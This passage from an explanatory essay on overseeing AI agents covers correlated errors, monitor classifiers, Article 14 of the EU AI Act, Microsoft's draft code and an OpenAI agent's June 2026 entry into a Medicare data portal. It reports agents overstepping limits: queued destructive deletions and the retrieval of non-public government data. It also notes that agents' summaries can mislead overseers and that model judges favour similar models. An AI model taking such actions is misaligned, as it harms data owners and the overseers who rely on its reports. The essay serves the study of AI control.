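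Anthropic describes a similar near miss in its own systems. During a long session, its agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person reading along might also have caught them, but only if they were still paying attention late in the session.

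Pausing an agent can also be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one system to another may leave some records in both systems and others in neither. Such a task needs the equivalent of minimal risk conditions, points where the data are complete and the agent can stop. Designers have to build these points in, because a stop button halts the agent wherever it is in the task.

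### Copies that fail alike

A company can run thousands of copies of one model. If one copy mistakes a live database for a test database because of a confusing name, the others will probably make the same mistake with that name. The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane may also have shared an error.

With agents, the reviewer may also be a model similar to the one it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve.

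This weakens the case for automatic review but does not defeat it. A classifier can catch many of an agent's mistakes even if the two share some blind spots, because it has a much narrower question to answer and does not also have to complete the task. Anthropic's trial also suggests that people's mistakes overlap with the classifier's. A company can reduce the overlap between agent and classifier by using a classifier from a different developer, or by adding fixed rules that do not depend on judgement. For example, a spending limit built into the payment system applies whether or not a model judges the purchase reasonable.

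### The agent writes the report

The Predator's camera showed the convoy at Uruzgan regardless of how anyone interpreted the video. An agent's supervisor often starts instead from what the agent has written, including its plan, progress notes, reasons for each command and final summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary will usually repeat the misunderstanding clearly and confidently. Lemkin could have lost his data by believing such a statement.

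Anthropic built the classifier to judge the user's requests and the agent's actions, and left out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the result. Human reviewers could similarly judge the changed files and test results before reading the agent's summary, like the participants who had to answer first in the experiments on automation bias.

Agents are also easier to investigate than cars and weapons, because software can record every command and reply exactly. An investigator doesn't have to guess what the agent did or what the supervisor saw. These records help with control only if somebody reads them in time to act.

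### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had assigned it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes this account and the following dates from documents that the government released to parliament.

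| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| The prime minister's office knows | Nine days after the email | About 92 |

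The agent took about an hour, and the first person who could have objected may not have learned of it until 54 days later. Even a reliable stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access only later, while reviewing past training and evaluation activity because of a separate incident in July. The review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. Reading even one billion runs for a minute each would take more than 8,000 people a year of full-time work, so people could not have supervised each run. Software had to select the runs worth reading, and it would have been most useful while the agent was still working.

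Limiting network access would have been better still. An agent can research medical spending from published statistics, and it would have had much less opportunity to do harm if it could reach only a list of approved sources and could not send its own instructions to a government server. Someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and a narrow list makes some research impossible, but those drawbacks seem acceptable for a test without the usual safeguards.

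The next 29 days are harder to excuse than the first 54, because OpenAI's security team already had the incident on record. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but it has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

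The government lost time as well. The email went to a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Control over an agent that acts on other people's systems depends partly on those people, who can fix the vulnerability or check their records only after someone tells them. They need a contact point that is monitored at night, and developers need a deadline for reporting to it.

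### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency called automation bias.

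The experiments on automation bias showed that awareness is a weak remedy. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who already knows the first one's answer is a much weaker check.

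Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 because the Act does not class ordinary programming as high-risk. The article would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that it would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

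Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers the model's behaviour rather than the overseer's tools. The company published the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 and intends it to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

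Accepting shutdown is essential, because a stop button is useless if the software resists it. But nobody tried to shut the agent down in the Medicare case, so the second requirement would have mattered more. An agent that followed it would have reported that the data were not public and ended the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it under pressure to finish, so limits on access are still needed alongside the code.

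### What carries over from cars, drones and weapons

Of the controls used on weapons, limits set in advance carry over best to AI agents. Limits on a weapon's area, duration and number of attacks correspond to limits on which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, how long it can run and how much it can do. As with weapons, a limit on quantity holds even when the other assumptions are wrong. If an office agent can send at most 20 emails without approval, each to one person, a misunderstanding reaches at most 20 people. These limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring. Users who find limits tiresome tend to remove them. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

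Companies should test an agent's stop control as well as provide one. An agent may have started other agents, scheduled a later job or sent instructions to an outside service, and closing its window may not stop any of these. A useful drill would stop an agent without warning in the middle of a realistic task and count the actions that took place afterwards. It should also check whether the data are still usable, since a "safe state" under Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than the agent stopping.

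When nobody answers a prompt, most agents can stop more easily than a car in traffic, because they can save their work and wait. A prompt missed overnight only delays the work until morning. Waiting is the wrong default for an agent that keeps a live service running, such as a hospital's appointment system. For those tasks, the company needs a person on call, plus either a system that can safely wait longer or a simple program that can take over. Letting the agent proceed after a fixed time would count a supervisor's silence as approval, even if the supervisor was asleep.

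Supervisors of AI agents will face surges of requests like those Waymo has faced. Agents that work overnight all deliver their results at the start of the day, and a faulty update or network failure can send every agent back to its supervisor at once. Suppose five engineers can each spend four hours a day on review, and their agents produce a total of 30 changes a night that each take an hour to check. The team can check 20 a day, so 10 are left over on the first day and 50 by the end of a five-day week. The team can hire more reviewers or limit how many unchecked changes the agents may have outstanding. Limiting unchecked changes is cheaper, and a software team, unlike a robotaxi company, can hold back its agents without stranding passengers.

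Agent makers do better than robotaxi companies only in publishing intervention rates. Still, Anthropic chose which figures to release, and shares of flagged sessions don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions. Regulators and customers would learn more from the number of harmful actions per million, the share that a person caught before they took effect, and how long people took to discover the rest.

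Employers can collect some of this data themselves by planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, and measuring the share their staff refuse. If that share is close to 13.6%, they should not list "human approval" among their safeguards.
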